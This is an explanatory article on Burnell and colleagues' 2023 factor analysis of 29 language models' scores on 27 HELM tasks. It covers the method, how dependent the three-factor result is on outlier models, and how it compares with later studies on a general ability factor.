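# The 2023 factor analysis of language model capabilities by Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo

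## What factor analysis does, and the data it was given

A large language model is a program that has learned to predict text, and the same program can summarise a news story, work out a sum and answer questions about a film script. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) asked whether success at such different tasks rests on one ability or several. They concluded that the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks reflect three abilities, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (the bare prediction of text). The three abilities correlate, but a model can be strong in one and weak in another. Han Hao and Andrew Conway, of New Mexico State University, come from the psychology of human intelligence. Ryan Burnell, a cognitive scientist at Cambridge and the Alan Turing Institute, and José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat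 Politècnica de València, work on AI evaluation.

Burnell, Hao, Conway and Hernández-Orallo reached their result by factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among many test scores by a few unobserved variables. Psychologists have used it on people for over a century, and some of their old disagreements apply here too.

### Correlation, g and the hierarchy of abilities

Suppose a hundred people take a vocabulary test and a mental arithmetic test. The correlation between their scores is 1 if the scores rise together in an exact straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in an exact straight line as the other rises. Correlation depends on differences between people, so if everyone had the same arithmetic score, there would be no correlation to compute, however good they all were. Likewise, factor analysis can detect an ability in language models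 only if some models in the sample have more of it than others. It describes how the models differ, not how any one of them works inside.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on nearly all the others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation among human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, explains this pattern.

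Researchers still dispute what g is. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) distinguishes "psychometric g", the factor that accounts for the largest share of the variance common to a set of tests, from "theoretical g", whatever mechanism in the brain might produce that factor. Anyone with a table of positive correlations can compute psychometric g, but theoretical g is a conjecture, and even John Carroll, who defended g, allowed that it might be a mathematical artefact.

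Burnell and colleagues start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in layers, with many narrow skills at the bottom, a handful of broad abilities above them and, in Carroll's version, g at the top. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review of theories of high ability, counts eight broad abilities and over seventy narrow ones in Carroll's 1993 scheme. John Horn, who had developed his own theory with Raymond Cattell, rejected the top layer. According to McGrew, the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint name in 1999 for practical reasons, and both Horn and Carroll came to dislike the impression that they agreed. The theory therefore supports the idea of several broad abilities but leaves open whether there is anything above them.

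Burnell and colleagues give three examples of the broad abilities: fluid intelligence (solving complex new problems), reading and writing ability, and domain knowledge. They expected language models to have several abilities too, partly because researchers have found several in humans, pigeons and chimpanzees, but they had no theory of which ones.

### The factor model

In the notation of Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis on the same problem, the model is

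x = Lf + e

Here x lists one test taker's scores on p tasks, and f lists that test taker's standings on k factors, called factor scores. L is a table with p rows and k columns. Its entries, called loadings, are the weights of each factor in each task. The last term, e, is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain, such as the effects of luck, a badly worded question, or a skill that only one task needs. In the 2023 study p is 27 and k turned out to be 3, so L has 81 loadings. L is the same for all test takers, but each has its own x, f and e.

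Two tasks that share a factor can correlate even if neither influences the other. In an invented example, tasks A and B share one factor, f, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, and the factor and both scores have mean 0 and variance 1. The scores are 0.9f + e₁ for task A and 0.8f + e₂ for task B, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors. Because the scores are standardised, their correlation is the average of their product. Every term in that product that contains an error averages to zero, because the errors are unrelated to the factor and to each other. The remaining term is 0.9 × 0.8 × f², and f² averages 1, so the tasks correlate at 0.72. The square of a loading is the factor's share of the task's variance, which is 81 per cent for A and 64 per cent for B.

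An analyst has to work backward from correlations to loadings. Two tasks are too few for that, because a correlation of 0.72 could come from loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 or from loadings of 0.96 and 0.75. A third task makes it possible to tell which is right. If task C correlates at 0.45 with A and at 0.40 with B, then A's squared loading must be 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81, so its loading is 0.9. This is why a factor normally needs at least three tasks. With 27 tasks there are 351 correlations, and no small set of factors will reproduce them all exactly, so the software looks for the loadings that come closest.

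When a model has more than one factor, many sets of loadings fit the data equally well. *Bayesian Exploratory Factor Analysis*, an econometrics paper by Conti, Frühwirth-Schnatter and colleagues (2014), explains that multiplying L by any invertible matrix and f by its inverse leaves the implied correlations unchanged. Analysts therefore choose the version that is easiest to interpret, in which each task loads heavily on one factor and hardly at all on the rest. This step is called rotation. An orthogonal rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated. An oblique rotation lets them correlate, which Louis Thurstone, who developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s, thought was closer to reality. If A and B in the example belonged to two different factors that correlate at 0.5, the tasks would still correlate, at 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. A model without g can therefore still produce a positive manifold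 if its factors correlate. Oblique loadings are weights, as in a regression, and can slightly exceed 1.

The method described above is exploratory factor analysis, in which every loading is estimated from the data and the researcher interprets the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tasks belong to each factor, fixes the other loadings at zero and tests whether the data fit. Burnell and colleagues used exploratory analysis because they had no theory to confirm.

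Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis and is often used for the same purpose. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores, and the first one captures as much of their variance as any single sum can. Kearns points out that this amounts to the factor model with e set to zero, so all variance counts as shared. If a benchmark's odd answer format lowers certain models' scores, factor analysis can assign that effect to the benchmark's error term, whereas principal component analysis has to include it in the components. This difference matters when comparing Burnell's result with later work, some of which uses principal components.

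### The models and the tasks

The scores came from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, or HELM (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford project that ran 30 models on 42 test scenarios. Before HELM, the average model had results on only 17.9 per cent of the benchmark's core scenarios. Liang and colleagues raised that to 96 per cent and gave every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples. Factor analysis needs a nearly full table of scores. Developers' own published results would have mixed differences between models with differences in testing. Liang and colleagues report that changes in prompting could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30 to 80 per cent. They kept their prompts simple and acknowledged that more elaborate ones might lead to qualitatively different findings.

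Burnell and colleagues included a model if it was missing scores on at most two of their tasks. Comparing the two lists of models shows that 23 of HELM's original 30 qualified. Of the other seven, two were code-writing models and five were models for which HELM could not obtain the word probabilities that several tasks require. Six models added to HELM later brought the sample to 29. The 29 models were released between May 2020 and January 2023 and have from 0.41 to 530 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Eight had been instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions and answer questions.

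The 29 models are a small sample, and many are closely related. OpenAI supplied nine and Cohere eight, many of them different sizes or successive releases of the same system, so there are fewer than 29 independent cases. Burnell and colleagues name Google among the developers, but their table has no Google model. Some of the listed sizes are also questionable. The table gives OpenAI's ada, babbage and curie 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, while Liang and colleagues give 0.35, 1.3 and 6.7 billion. This discrepancy doesn't affect the factors, which come from the scores alone, but it matters for any claim about how ability relates to size.

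Burnell and colleagues counted 34 tasks in the HELM data and kept 27. They dropped tasks on which many models had no score, tasks without a clear cognitive basis (such as filling in missing cells of a data table), and one of two nearly identical versions of a question-answering test. Each extra task adds loadings to estimate, and 29 models were too few to estimate many.

Burnell then labelled each remaining task with the main ability he judged it to test.

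| Label | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | NaturalQuestions, QuAC, BoolQ, NarrativeQA (questions on a text); XSUM, CNN/DailyMail (news summaries); IMDB (sentiment of film reviews); CivilComments (spotting toxic comments); RAFT (sorting texts into classes) |
| Language modelling | The Pile, ICE, TwitterAAE (predicting running text); BLiMP (telling an acceptable sentence from a faulty twin) |
| Domain knowledge | TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, WikiFact |
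| Fluid reasoning | Two synthetic pattern tasks, one in symbols and one in plain English; LSAT (law school logic puzzles) |
| Mathematical reasoning | GSM8K, MATH |
| Inductive reasoning | BBQ, LegalSupport |
| Deductive reasoning | bAbI (tracking objects through a story); Dyck (closing nested brackets) |
| Commonsense reasoning | OpenbookQA |
| Mixed | MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) |

The labels are used only after the calculation, to interpret the factors, but they strongly influence that interpretation even though they are one person's judgement. Some are debatable. HELM includes BBQ as a test of social bias, and HellaSwag is labelled "domain knowledge" in the paper's table but described as the commonsense reasoning task in its text. The labels also make finer distinctions than the theory behind them. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, as *Intelligence across humans and machines*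 describes it, induction and quantitative reasoning both fall under fluid intelligence, so a student of human abilities would expect the fluid, mathematical and inductive tasks to form a single factor.

On tasks where the model predicts running text, HELM measures its error in bits per byte, so lower scores are better. The published correlations between these tasks and the others are mostly positive, so Burnell and colleagues must have reversed the scale.

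### The steps of the analysis

The analyst must first decide how many factors to keep, and no formula settles this beyond dispute. A common aid is the scree plot, a graph of the eigenvalues of the correlation table in descending order. An eigenvalue is the amount of variance that one dimension accounts for, measured in units of one task's variance, so the eigenvalues for 27 tasks add up to 27. The analyst looks for the place where the curve flattens, or keeps every dimension with an eigenvalue above 1, which means it accounts for more variance than a single task does. Burnell and colleagues read their plot as favouring three or four factors. They then applied the Hull method, which weighs each solution's fit against its complexity to find the point after which another factor improves the fit only slightly, and it indicated three factors.

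With the number of factors fixed, they estimated the loadings by maximum likelihood, which chooses the loadings that make the observed correlations most probable. They then rotated the result with oblimin, a standard oblique method. A three-factor model of 27 tasks has 105 free parameters by the usual count, which is a lot to estimate from data on 29 models.

Three indices are customary for judging the fit. All of them start from χ², which measures the gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies, and from d, the degrees of freedom (273 in this case). If the model were exactly right, χ² would come out near d. Write χ²₀ and d₀ for the same quantities in a null model where no task correlates with any other, and N for the number of test takers:

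- **RMSEA** (root mean square error of approximation) = √[(χ² − d) / (d(N − 1))]. This is the misfit per degree of freedom, and 0 is perfect.
- **CFI** (comparative fit index) = 1 − (χ² − d) / (χ²₀ − d₀). This is the share of the null model's misfit that the factors remove, and 1 is perfect.
- **TLI** (Tucker-Lewis index) = (χ²₀/d₀ − χ²/d) / (χ²₀/d₀ − 1). It makes a similar comparison but charges more for extra factors.

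Kearns gives the usual thresholds for how well a factor model fits the data. The fit is acceptable if CFI and TLI are at least 0.90 and RMSEA is at most 0.10, and excellent if CFI and TLI are at least 0.95 and RMSEA is at most 0.06. The three-factor solution met none of the thresholds for an acceptable fit, which Burnell and colleagues had expected because the sample was so small.

Burnell and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, using the Bayesian method of Conti and colleagues, who had criticised the classical procedure for relying on a series of separate judgement calls, each of which substantially affects the result. Their method estimates the number of factors, the assignment of tasks to factors and the loadings together, and finds which combinations are most probable given the data. It allows factors to correlate, but each task can load on at most one factor, and each factor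 needs at least three tasks. On the HELM scores, the most probable number of factors was again three.

Burnell and colleagues took the agreement between the two analyses as a reason for confidence, since Bayesian methods cope better with small samples. The agreement does show that finding three factors did not depend on the Hull method or on oblimin. But both analyses used the same 29 models, so any peculiarity of that sample would affect both. The one-factor rule also excludes in advance a general factor that loads on every task alongside the more specific ones.

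## The three factors and how firmly they stand

### The tasks behind each factor

Each factor is named after the tasks that load on it most heavily. The table lists each of the 27 tasks under the factor on which it has its highest loading in the maximum likelihood analysis by Burnell and colleagues.

| Factor | Tasks and loadings | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | XSUM 0.91, HellaSwag 0.88, NarrativeQA 0.86, CNN/DailyMail 0.85, IMDB 0.84, WikiFact 0.82, OpenbookQA 0.80, NaturalQuestions 0.76, BoolQ 0.72, RAFT 0.63, QuAC 0.60, bAbI 0.44 | 33% |
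| Reasoning | TruthfulQA 1.03, BBQ 1.01, GSM8K 0.96, synthetic patterns in plain English 0.88, MATH 0.86, CivilComments 0.83, synthetic patterns in symbols 0.74, MMLU 0.64, LegalSupport 0.48, LSAT 0.46 | 31% |
| Language modelling | TwitterAAE 1.00, ICE 0.90, The Pile 0.88, BLiMP 0.80, Dyck 0.45 | 17% |

Comprehension covers summarising a text, answering questions about it and judging its tone, but also recalling facts (WikiFact) and choosing the most likely ending for an everyday scene (HellaSwag). Reasoning covers mathematics, pattern puzzles and some less obvious tasks. Language modelling consists mostly of predicting running text. Together the three factors account for 82 per cent of the variance in the scores, although their individual shares, once rounded, add up to 81.

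Reasoning explains 31 per cent of the variance and language modelling 17 per cent, but the paper numbers its factors inconsistently, so the two are easy to swap. Its table of variance explained lists 0.33, 0.31 and 0.17 for F1, F2 and F3, while the loadings from the same analysis label language modelling F2 and reasoning F3. Language modelling can't explain 31 per cent, because that equals the total variance of about eight of the 27 tasks, and only four tasks load heavily on language modelling. Summing the squares of a factor's published loadings, adding the part it shares with the other two factors and dividing by 27 gives 0.33 for comprehension, 0.31 for reasoning and 0.17 for language modelling.

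The loadings can also be checked against the correlations they are supposed to explain. In the order comprehension, language modelling, reasoning, the mathematics test GSM8K has loadings of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.96, and HellaSwag has 0.88, 0.21 and −0.04. The two tasks have almost no factor in common: multiplying their loadings factor by factor and adding up the products gives 0.001. But the factors themselves correlate, and each pair of factors adds something:

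- Comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51, which adds 0.51 × (0.04 × −0.04 + 0.96 × 0.88) = 0.430.
- Language modelling and reasoning correlate at 0.22, which adds 0.22 × (0.02 × −0.04 + 0.96 × 0.21) = 0.044.
- Comprehension and language modelling correlate at 0.43, which adds 0.43 × (0.04 × 0.21 + 0.02 × 0.88) = 0.011.

The total is 0.49, close to the correlation of 0.50 reported in the paper's appendix. Nearly all of it comes from the link between comprehension and reasoning. Other pairs match less closely. For the CNN/DailyMail news summaries and the plain-English pattern task, the same calculation gives 0.27, while the reported correlation is 0.46.

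### How well the names fit

Of the three factor names, "language modelling" is the easiest to defend. TwitterAAE, ICE and The Pile all measure how well a model predicts text, and their scores correlate at 0.91 to 0.96. BLiMP tests whether a model can tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one, which is a slightly different skill, but it still loads on the factor at 0.80.

The name "comprehension" suits most of the factor's tasks, but the task with the highest loading (0.91) is XSUM, where a program scores the summaries. Liang and colleagues found that automatic scoring on both news summary tasks largely missed the differences in quality they observed between models. The high loading therefore means that XSUM scores rise and fall with scores on the other comprehension tasks, but it is less clear whether the quality of the summaries does too.

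Most of the problems are with the "reasoning" factor. The two tasks that load highest on it are BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a model has to work out the answer to such questions "in the moment" instead of relying on stored knowledge that may mislead it. That explanation is plausible for both tasks but harder to extend to CivilComments, where the model only has to decide whether an online comment is toxic. Burnell labelled CivilComments a comprehension task, yet it loads at 0.83 on reasoning and 0.11 on comprehension, and the paper contains no explanation for this.

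Some tasks that look like reasoning load weakly on the factor. The two that Burnell labelled deductive, bAbI and Dyck, have loadings of 0.40 and 0.28. He and his co-authors infer that the factor may mainly represent complex inductive reasoning, which means working out a rule from cases rather than deducing what follows from premises. This would explain the loadings of bAbI and Dyck, and that of BBQ if one accepts its label as an inductive task.

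Other tasks make the proposal harder to support, though, because the split between induction and deduction doesn't match which tasks load on the reasoning factor. Liang and colleagues built the plain-English pattern task to test deduction, yet it loads at 0.88 on that factor. The answer to a GSM8K word problem also follows from the facts it states. LegalSupport, which Burnell labelled inductive, divides almost evenly between reasoning (0.48) and comprehension (0.47). bAbI isn't purely deductive, since its 20 types of question include induction, and its loadings are spread over all three factors. Dyck loads most heavily on language modelling, perhaps because closing a series of brackets means continuing a string correctly.

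LSAT fits the factors poorly in a different way. They account for only about 21 per cent of its variance, as calculated from the loadings, and the Bayesian analysis assigned it to no factor at all. Burnell and colleagues consider its moderate loading of 0.46 on reasoning sensible for a task designed to test fluid reasoning. But most models scored around 20 per cent on these five-option questions, which is what guessing would achieve. Differences between models that guess are mostly luck, which doesn't correlate with results on other tests. The poor fit is therefore weak evidence about whether logic puzzles require a separate ability.

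The format of the questions may matter too. HELM presented MMLU's questions in an exam layout, with all the options listed together, but scored HellaSwag by the probability a model gave to each ending separately. When Liang and colleagues tried both methods on HellaSwag, Meta's largest OPT model scored 79.1 per cent with separate options and 30.2 per cent with the exam layout. So a model could do badly on an exam-style task because it couldn't handle the layout. This might explain part of the gap between MMLU and HellaSwag, but it can't explain the whole reasoning factor, because GSM8K and MATH require worked answers and don't provide options.

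### The outlying models

A simpler pattern fits the awkward tasks better than induction does. The next table compares text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model from 2022, with the best of the other models in both HELM's first release and the sample of 29. The accuracies, in per cent, are from Liang and colleagues, and the loadings are from the 2023 study.

| Task | text-davinci-002 | Best other model | Loading on reasoning |
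|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 62.0 | 36.2 | 1.03 |
| BBQ | 89.5 | 44.9 | 1.01 |
| GSM8K | 35.0 | 16 at most | 0.96 |
| Synthetic patterns, plain English | 65.1 | 29.4 | 0.88 |
| CivilComments | 66.8 | about 61 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 49.8 | 0.64 |
| Dyck | 59.4 | 78.4 | 0.28 |
| WikiFact | 38.5 | 34.3 | 0.26 |

Tasks on which text-davinci-002 was far ahead load heavily on "reasoning", regardless of what they test. Its lead on CivilComments is small in percentage points but large compared with the spread of the other models, most of which scored between 50 and 55 per cent. On Dyck, another model was well ahead, and the loading is low.

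The factor scores, which measure each model's distance from the sample mean in standard deviations, show how much the results depend on text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003. On reasoning, text-davinci-003 scores 3.58 and text-davinci-002 scores 3.11, while the next-highest model, from Anthropic, scores 1.04. Fifteen of the 29 models score between −0.42 and −0.60, probably because many of the reasoning tasks were too hard to distinguish between them.

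One way to measure a model's influence on a factor is to square every model's score and calculate that model's share of the total. The two davinci models account for about 78 per cent of the total on reasoning. On language modelling, the smallest InstructGPT model, text-ada-001, has a score of −4.00 and accounts for about 56 per cent by itself. Influence is more evenly spread on comprehension, where no model accounts for more than 18 per cent.

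A few extreme cases can create a correlation where there would otherwise be none. Suppose 27 models have scores on two unrelated tasks, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each. Now add two models that score 5 on both tasks. The correlation across all 29 rises from 0 to about 0.63, although among the original 27, a model's score on the first task still doesn't help predict its score on the second. If the same two models are far ahead on eight or nine tasks, those tasks will all correlate, and factor analysis will tend to group them together. The result would look much like a reasoning factor.

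Outliers can raise or lower the correlations between the factors. The published scores for comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.52 across all 29 models, but at 0.63 without the two davinci models. Those two are far ahead on reasoning but not on comprehension, where a Cohere model scores highest, so including them makes the two abilities look more separate than they are among the other models. Removing text-ada-001, which did very badly on both comprehension and language modelling, lowers the correlation between those factors from 0.49 to 0.33. These figures are based on the published factor scores, which hold the factors fixed, so they can't show whether the same three factors would emerge from the smaller samples.

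Even so, the davinci models should not necessarily have been left out. *Distribution of Variables by Method of Outlier Detection* warns that outliers distort correlations, harm factor analysis and can form a cluster of their own, but adds that removing them is not always advisable. The davinci models were among the best language models of their time, and their lead on mathematics and pattern puzzles was real, not a measurement error. OpenAI's code-writing model code-davinci-002, which was not in the sample, did even better on both.

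The "reasoning" factor may capture how language models differed in general, or mainly how two successive OpenAI models differed from the rest. In the second case, the factor could reflect anything those two models had in common, including their training.

### Sample size and fit

Even without the outliers, 29 models would be very few for 27 tasks. The fit is correspondingly poor, with a CFI of 0.70, a TLI of 0.61 and an RMSEA of 0.26, all far from the usual thresholds. The RMSEA implies a χ² of roughly 790, compared with about 273 for an exactly correct model.

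Burnell and colleagues blame the poor fit on the small sample. This is probably part of the reason, since χ² tends to come out too high when there are hardly more test takers than tests. But the fit would also be poor if three factors were too few, or if some tasks shared something the factors don't capture, such as a format. With 29 models, it is difficult to tell these explanations apart.

Older textbooks recommend a sample of at least 100 or 200 test takers for factor analysis, or three to ten for every test. The 2023 study had about one model per test. But MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues (1999), in *Sample Size in Factor Analysis*, rejected all such fixed rules. They generated artificial data from known factors, drew samples of different sizes and checked how well factor analysis recovered the factors. The sample size needed depended mostly on communality, the share of a task's variance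 that the factors explain. When communalities were high and each factor had plenty of tasks, samples well below 100 could be enough. In the condition most like the 2023 study, with 20 variables, three factors and high communalities, 60 cases gave good results.

The tasks' high communalities are the best methodological defence of the three factors. Calculated from the published loadings, the average communality is about 0.81, and 24 of the 27 tasks are above 0.6, the level that MacCallum and colleagues suggest for small samples. There are also nine tasks per factor on average, although only four tasks load strongly on language modelling.

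The defence has limits. The smallest sample in the simulations was 60, about twice the 29 models in the 2023 study. The simulated data followed the factor model exactly, but the poor fit makes it doubtful that the HELM data do. The analysts in the simulations also knew the correct number of factors in advance. The communalities in the 2023 study are estimated from the same 29 models, and two or three outliers can inflate them just as they inflate correlations.

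The simulations also assumed random sampling from a population, but many of the 29 models are closely related. Liang and colleagues sorted HELM's original 30 models into 16 families, whose members differ only in size. If a company's training methods help on some tasks and hurt on others, every model in the family will show the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, and the analysis will count that pattern several times.

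### The Bayesian check

Burnell and colleagues knew that the sample was small, and their main answer is that the Bayesian analysis gave almost the same result. For 25 of the 27 tasks, the two analyses do agree on which factor the task loads on most heavily. The exceptions are LSAT, which the Bayesian method left out, and Dyck, which it moved from language modelling to comprehension. In the Bayesian analysis, GSM8K loads on reasoning at 0.87 instead of 0.96, and XSUM on comprehension at 0.84 instead of 0.91.

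When a sample is small, the results of a Bayesian analysis depend more on the priors, which are the analyst's assumptions about plausible values before seeing the data. *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts*, a systematic review of simulation studies, covers the broader family of methods that includes factor analysis. It concludes that vague default priors can produce severely biased estimates in small samples, often worse than those of conventional methods. The 2023 paper doesn't report which priors it used. The review gives no reason to think the paper's loadings are wrong, but using a Bayesian method doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

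The agreement between the two analyses also can't show whether the reasoning factor depends on outliers. Both used the same 29 models, so if the two davinci models cause the reasoning tasks to correlate, they do so in both.

The obvious test is to repeat the analysis without text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and text-ada-001. The paper doesn't report this, but its data and code are public. If the mathematics and pattern tasks still formed a separate factor among the remaining 26 models, the case for a general reasoning dimension would be much stronger. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the sample would be even smaller and most of the remaining models did badly on those tasks. It would be better to use a larger and more varied set of models, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) did. That study applied exploratory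 factor analysis to 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor instead of three.

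## Three abilities or one general ability

In the abstract of the 2023 study, Burnell and colleagues write that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". They don't define the phrase, and it could mean at least three things:

- A single factor can't reproduce the correlations among the 27 tasks.
- There is no general factor above comprehension, reasoning and language modelling.
- No single cause, such as one mechanism inside the models, produces the correlations.

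Some of these claims can be true while others are false. On Carroll's view of human abilities, for example, a general factor exists, but a single factor isn't enough to fit the scores. Someone can also accept g, the general factor, as a statistic but deny that it has a single cause.

Burnell and colleagues tested whether one factor is enough. The Hull method and the Bayesian analysis both compare different numbers of factors, and both favoured three. The published correlations also count against a single factor, by a check that goes back to Spearman. If one factor explained everything, the correlation between two tasks would be the product of their loadings. For the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH and the text-prediction tests ICE and TwitterAAE, the correlation of GSM8K with MATH times that of ICE with TwitterAAE would then equal the correlation of GSM8K with ICE times that of MATH with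 TwitterAAE, because each result would be the product of all four loadings. The published figures give 0.96 × 0.92 = 0.88 for the first and 0.30 × 0.29 = 0.09 for the second. Even with only 29 models, that gap is too large to put down to chance.

Testing for a general factor above the three would have required a different kind of model. In a second-order model, a general factor influences the tasks through the broad factors. In a bifactor model, every task loads directly on the general factor and may also load on a narrower factor that is unrelated to the general one. Burnell and colleagues report neither model, but their tables contain enough information to work out roughly what a general factor would look like.

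### A general factor in the published tables

Only five of the 351 correlations between tasks are negative, and the average is 0.56. The average alone sets a lower limit on the variance explained by the first principal component. If we add up a model's 27 standardised scores, the variance of the total is the sum of every entry in the correlation table, or 27 + 27 × 26 × 0.56 = 420. Dividing by 27 puts this variance on the same scale as a principal component's and gives 15.6. The first component captures at least as much variance as any other weighted sum on that scale, so it accounts for at least 15.6 of the 27 units of variance, or 58 per cent.

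A principal component also absorbs variance that belongs to single tasks, so 58 per cent overstates what the tasks have in common. The correlations between the three factors offer a stricter route. Suppose the factors correlate only because each loads on a general factor. Then each correlation is the product of two second-order loadings:

- comprehension × language modelling = 0.43
- comprehension × reasoning = 0.51
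- language modelling × reasoning = 0.22

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives 0.43 × 0.51 / 0.22, or almost exactly 1, for the square of the comprehension loading. Comprehension therefore loads at about 1.00 on the general factor, reasoning at 0.51 and language modelling at 0.43. When these figures are applied to the tasks, all 27 load positively on the general factor, from 0.22 for LSAT to 0.95 for HellaSwag, and the factor accounts for about 48 per cent of the total variance. According to Ilić and Gignac, the figure in human samples is typically 40 to 50 per cent.

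This calculation shows that a general factor is compatible with the published results, but it can't show that there is one. Three correlations determine three loadings exactly, which leaves no data to test the model. The correlations are also very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation between language modelling and reasoning runs from −0.14 to 0.53. If the true value were 0.40 and the other two correlations stayed the same, the loadings would be much more even, at 0.74 for comprehension, 0.69 for reasoning and 0.58 for language modelling. If it were 0.10, comprehension would need a loading of 1.48, which is impossible and would rule out the second-order model.

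A general factor this large doesn't appear in the original analysis because the factors were rotated. Suppose two mathematics tasks and two reading tasks all load at 0.8 on a general factor, and a second factor separates the subjects, with loadings of 0.4 for mathematics and −0.4 for reading. Tasks in the same subject then correlate at 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and tasks in different subjects at 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48. An oblique rotation can replace these two factors with a mathematics factor and a reading factor that correlate at 0.60. Each task then loads at 0.89 on its own subject's factor and at zero on the other, and the correlations between tasks don't change. The general factor no longer appears in the loadings, only in the correlation between the two new factors.

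An orthogonal rotation instead hides the general factor in the loadings, where each task loads at 0.85 on its own factor and 0.28 on the other. All these versions fit equally well. Burnell and colleagues chose a rotation that makes the factors easy to tell apart, which was reasonable for their purpose. But such rotations tend to break up a general factor, so its absence from the table of loadings is not evidence against it.

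### Later studies

Ilić and Gignac did test for a general factor, with far more models. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results, and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They chose 12 tests and assigned them in advance to four abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. All the correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.73.

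The model they had planned, with a general factor above the four abilities, failed because it gave two of the abilities negative error variances, which are impossible. A single factor also fit poorly (TLI 0.81, where they required 0.95), as did two factors, which correlated at 0.78. They settled on a bifactor model, in which all 12 tests load on a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also share a smaller one. To make it fit, they allowed extra correlations within three pairs of similar tests. The TLI rose to 0.98, and the general factor accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance.

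Ilić and Gignac arrived at this model after seeing the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it would be for a model planned in advance. Still, the general factor itself was clear, and they got very similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models. But it may not be the same general factor that the 2023 tables imply. Ilić and Gignac's strongest indicator was a set of mathematics questions, with a loading of 0.96. In the second-order calculation above, GSM8K has a general loading of only 0.54, and the general factor is nearly identical to comprehension.

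Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks and reported eight factors, compared with the three that Burnell and colleagues found. The eight factors, which they call skills, include general language understanding, long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. When they left out a random 30 per cent of the models, all eight reappeared with little change. Burnell and colleagues don't report this check for their three factors.

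However, this analysis couldn't have produced a general factor, because Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated. Some of their skills are also only weakly related to the tasks. The strongest task on "social and ethical judgment" is CivilComments, with a loading of 0.38, so the factor explains about 14 per cent of that task's variance. The eight skills also don't simply subdivide the three abilities of 2023. BBQ, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and CivilComments all loaded above 0.8 on the 2023 reasoning factor, but they help to define four different skills in this analysis. This is probably the most direct evidence that the reasoning factor depended on the models in the 2023 sample.

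In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76. They say the 2023 study inspired their analysis, but they took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models.

All these studies treat the structure of abilities as fixed. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether it changes as new kinds of model appear. He applied principal component analysis to scores on the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, a programming test. The first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It fell to 80 per cent among seven models from the following months, and to 64 per cent among four released from September 2024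 onward, when models trained to reason at length arrived. Krakauer suggests that models are specialising, though a general factor remains.

That may be true, but these figures support it only very weakly. Four models can yield at most three components, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. Krakauer himself says that four models can't confirm a second factor. When he pooled models from all periods, the first component explained more than 90 per cent of the variance throughout.

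He also removed the first component from a set of five benchmarks. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24, which he interprets as evidence of specialised abilities that the general factor had been masking. But the negative mean is mostly a result of how the calculation works. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores add up to roughly zero, and a high score on one has to be offset by low scores on others. Five such scores with similar variances will have a mean correlation of about −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH still correlated positively with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K still correlated positively with HumanEval.

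### Why the number of factors varies

| Study | Models | Tasks | Rule for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method; Bayesian analysis | Three correlated factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | General factor (65.6%) and one smaller factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1; 85% of variance | Eight uncorrelated factors |
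| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | One factor (75%) |
| Krakauer, main analysis | 19 | 5 | Eigenvalues above 1 | One component (90%) |

The percentages in the last column aren't directly comparable, because Krakauer's is for a principal component. Ilić and Gignac's mean correlation of 0.73 implies, by the same formula as before, that the first principal component would explain at least 75 per cent of the variance, about ten points more than their general factor does.

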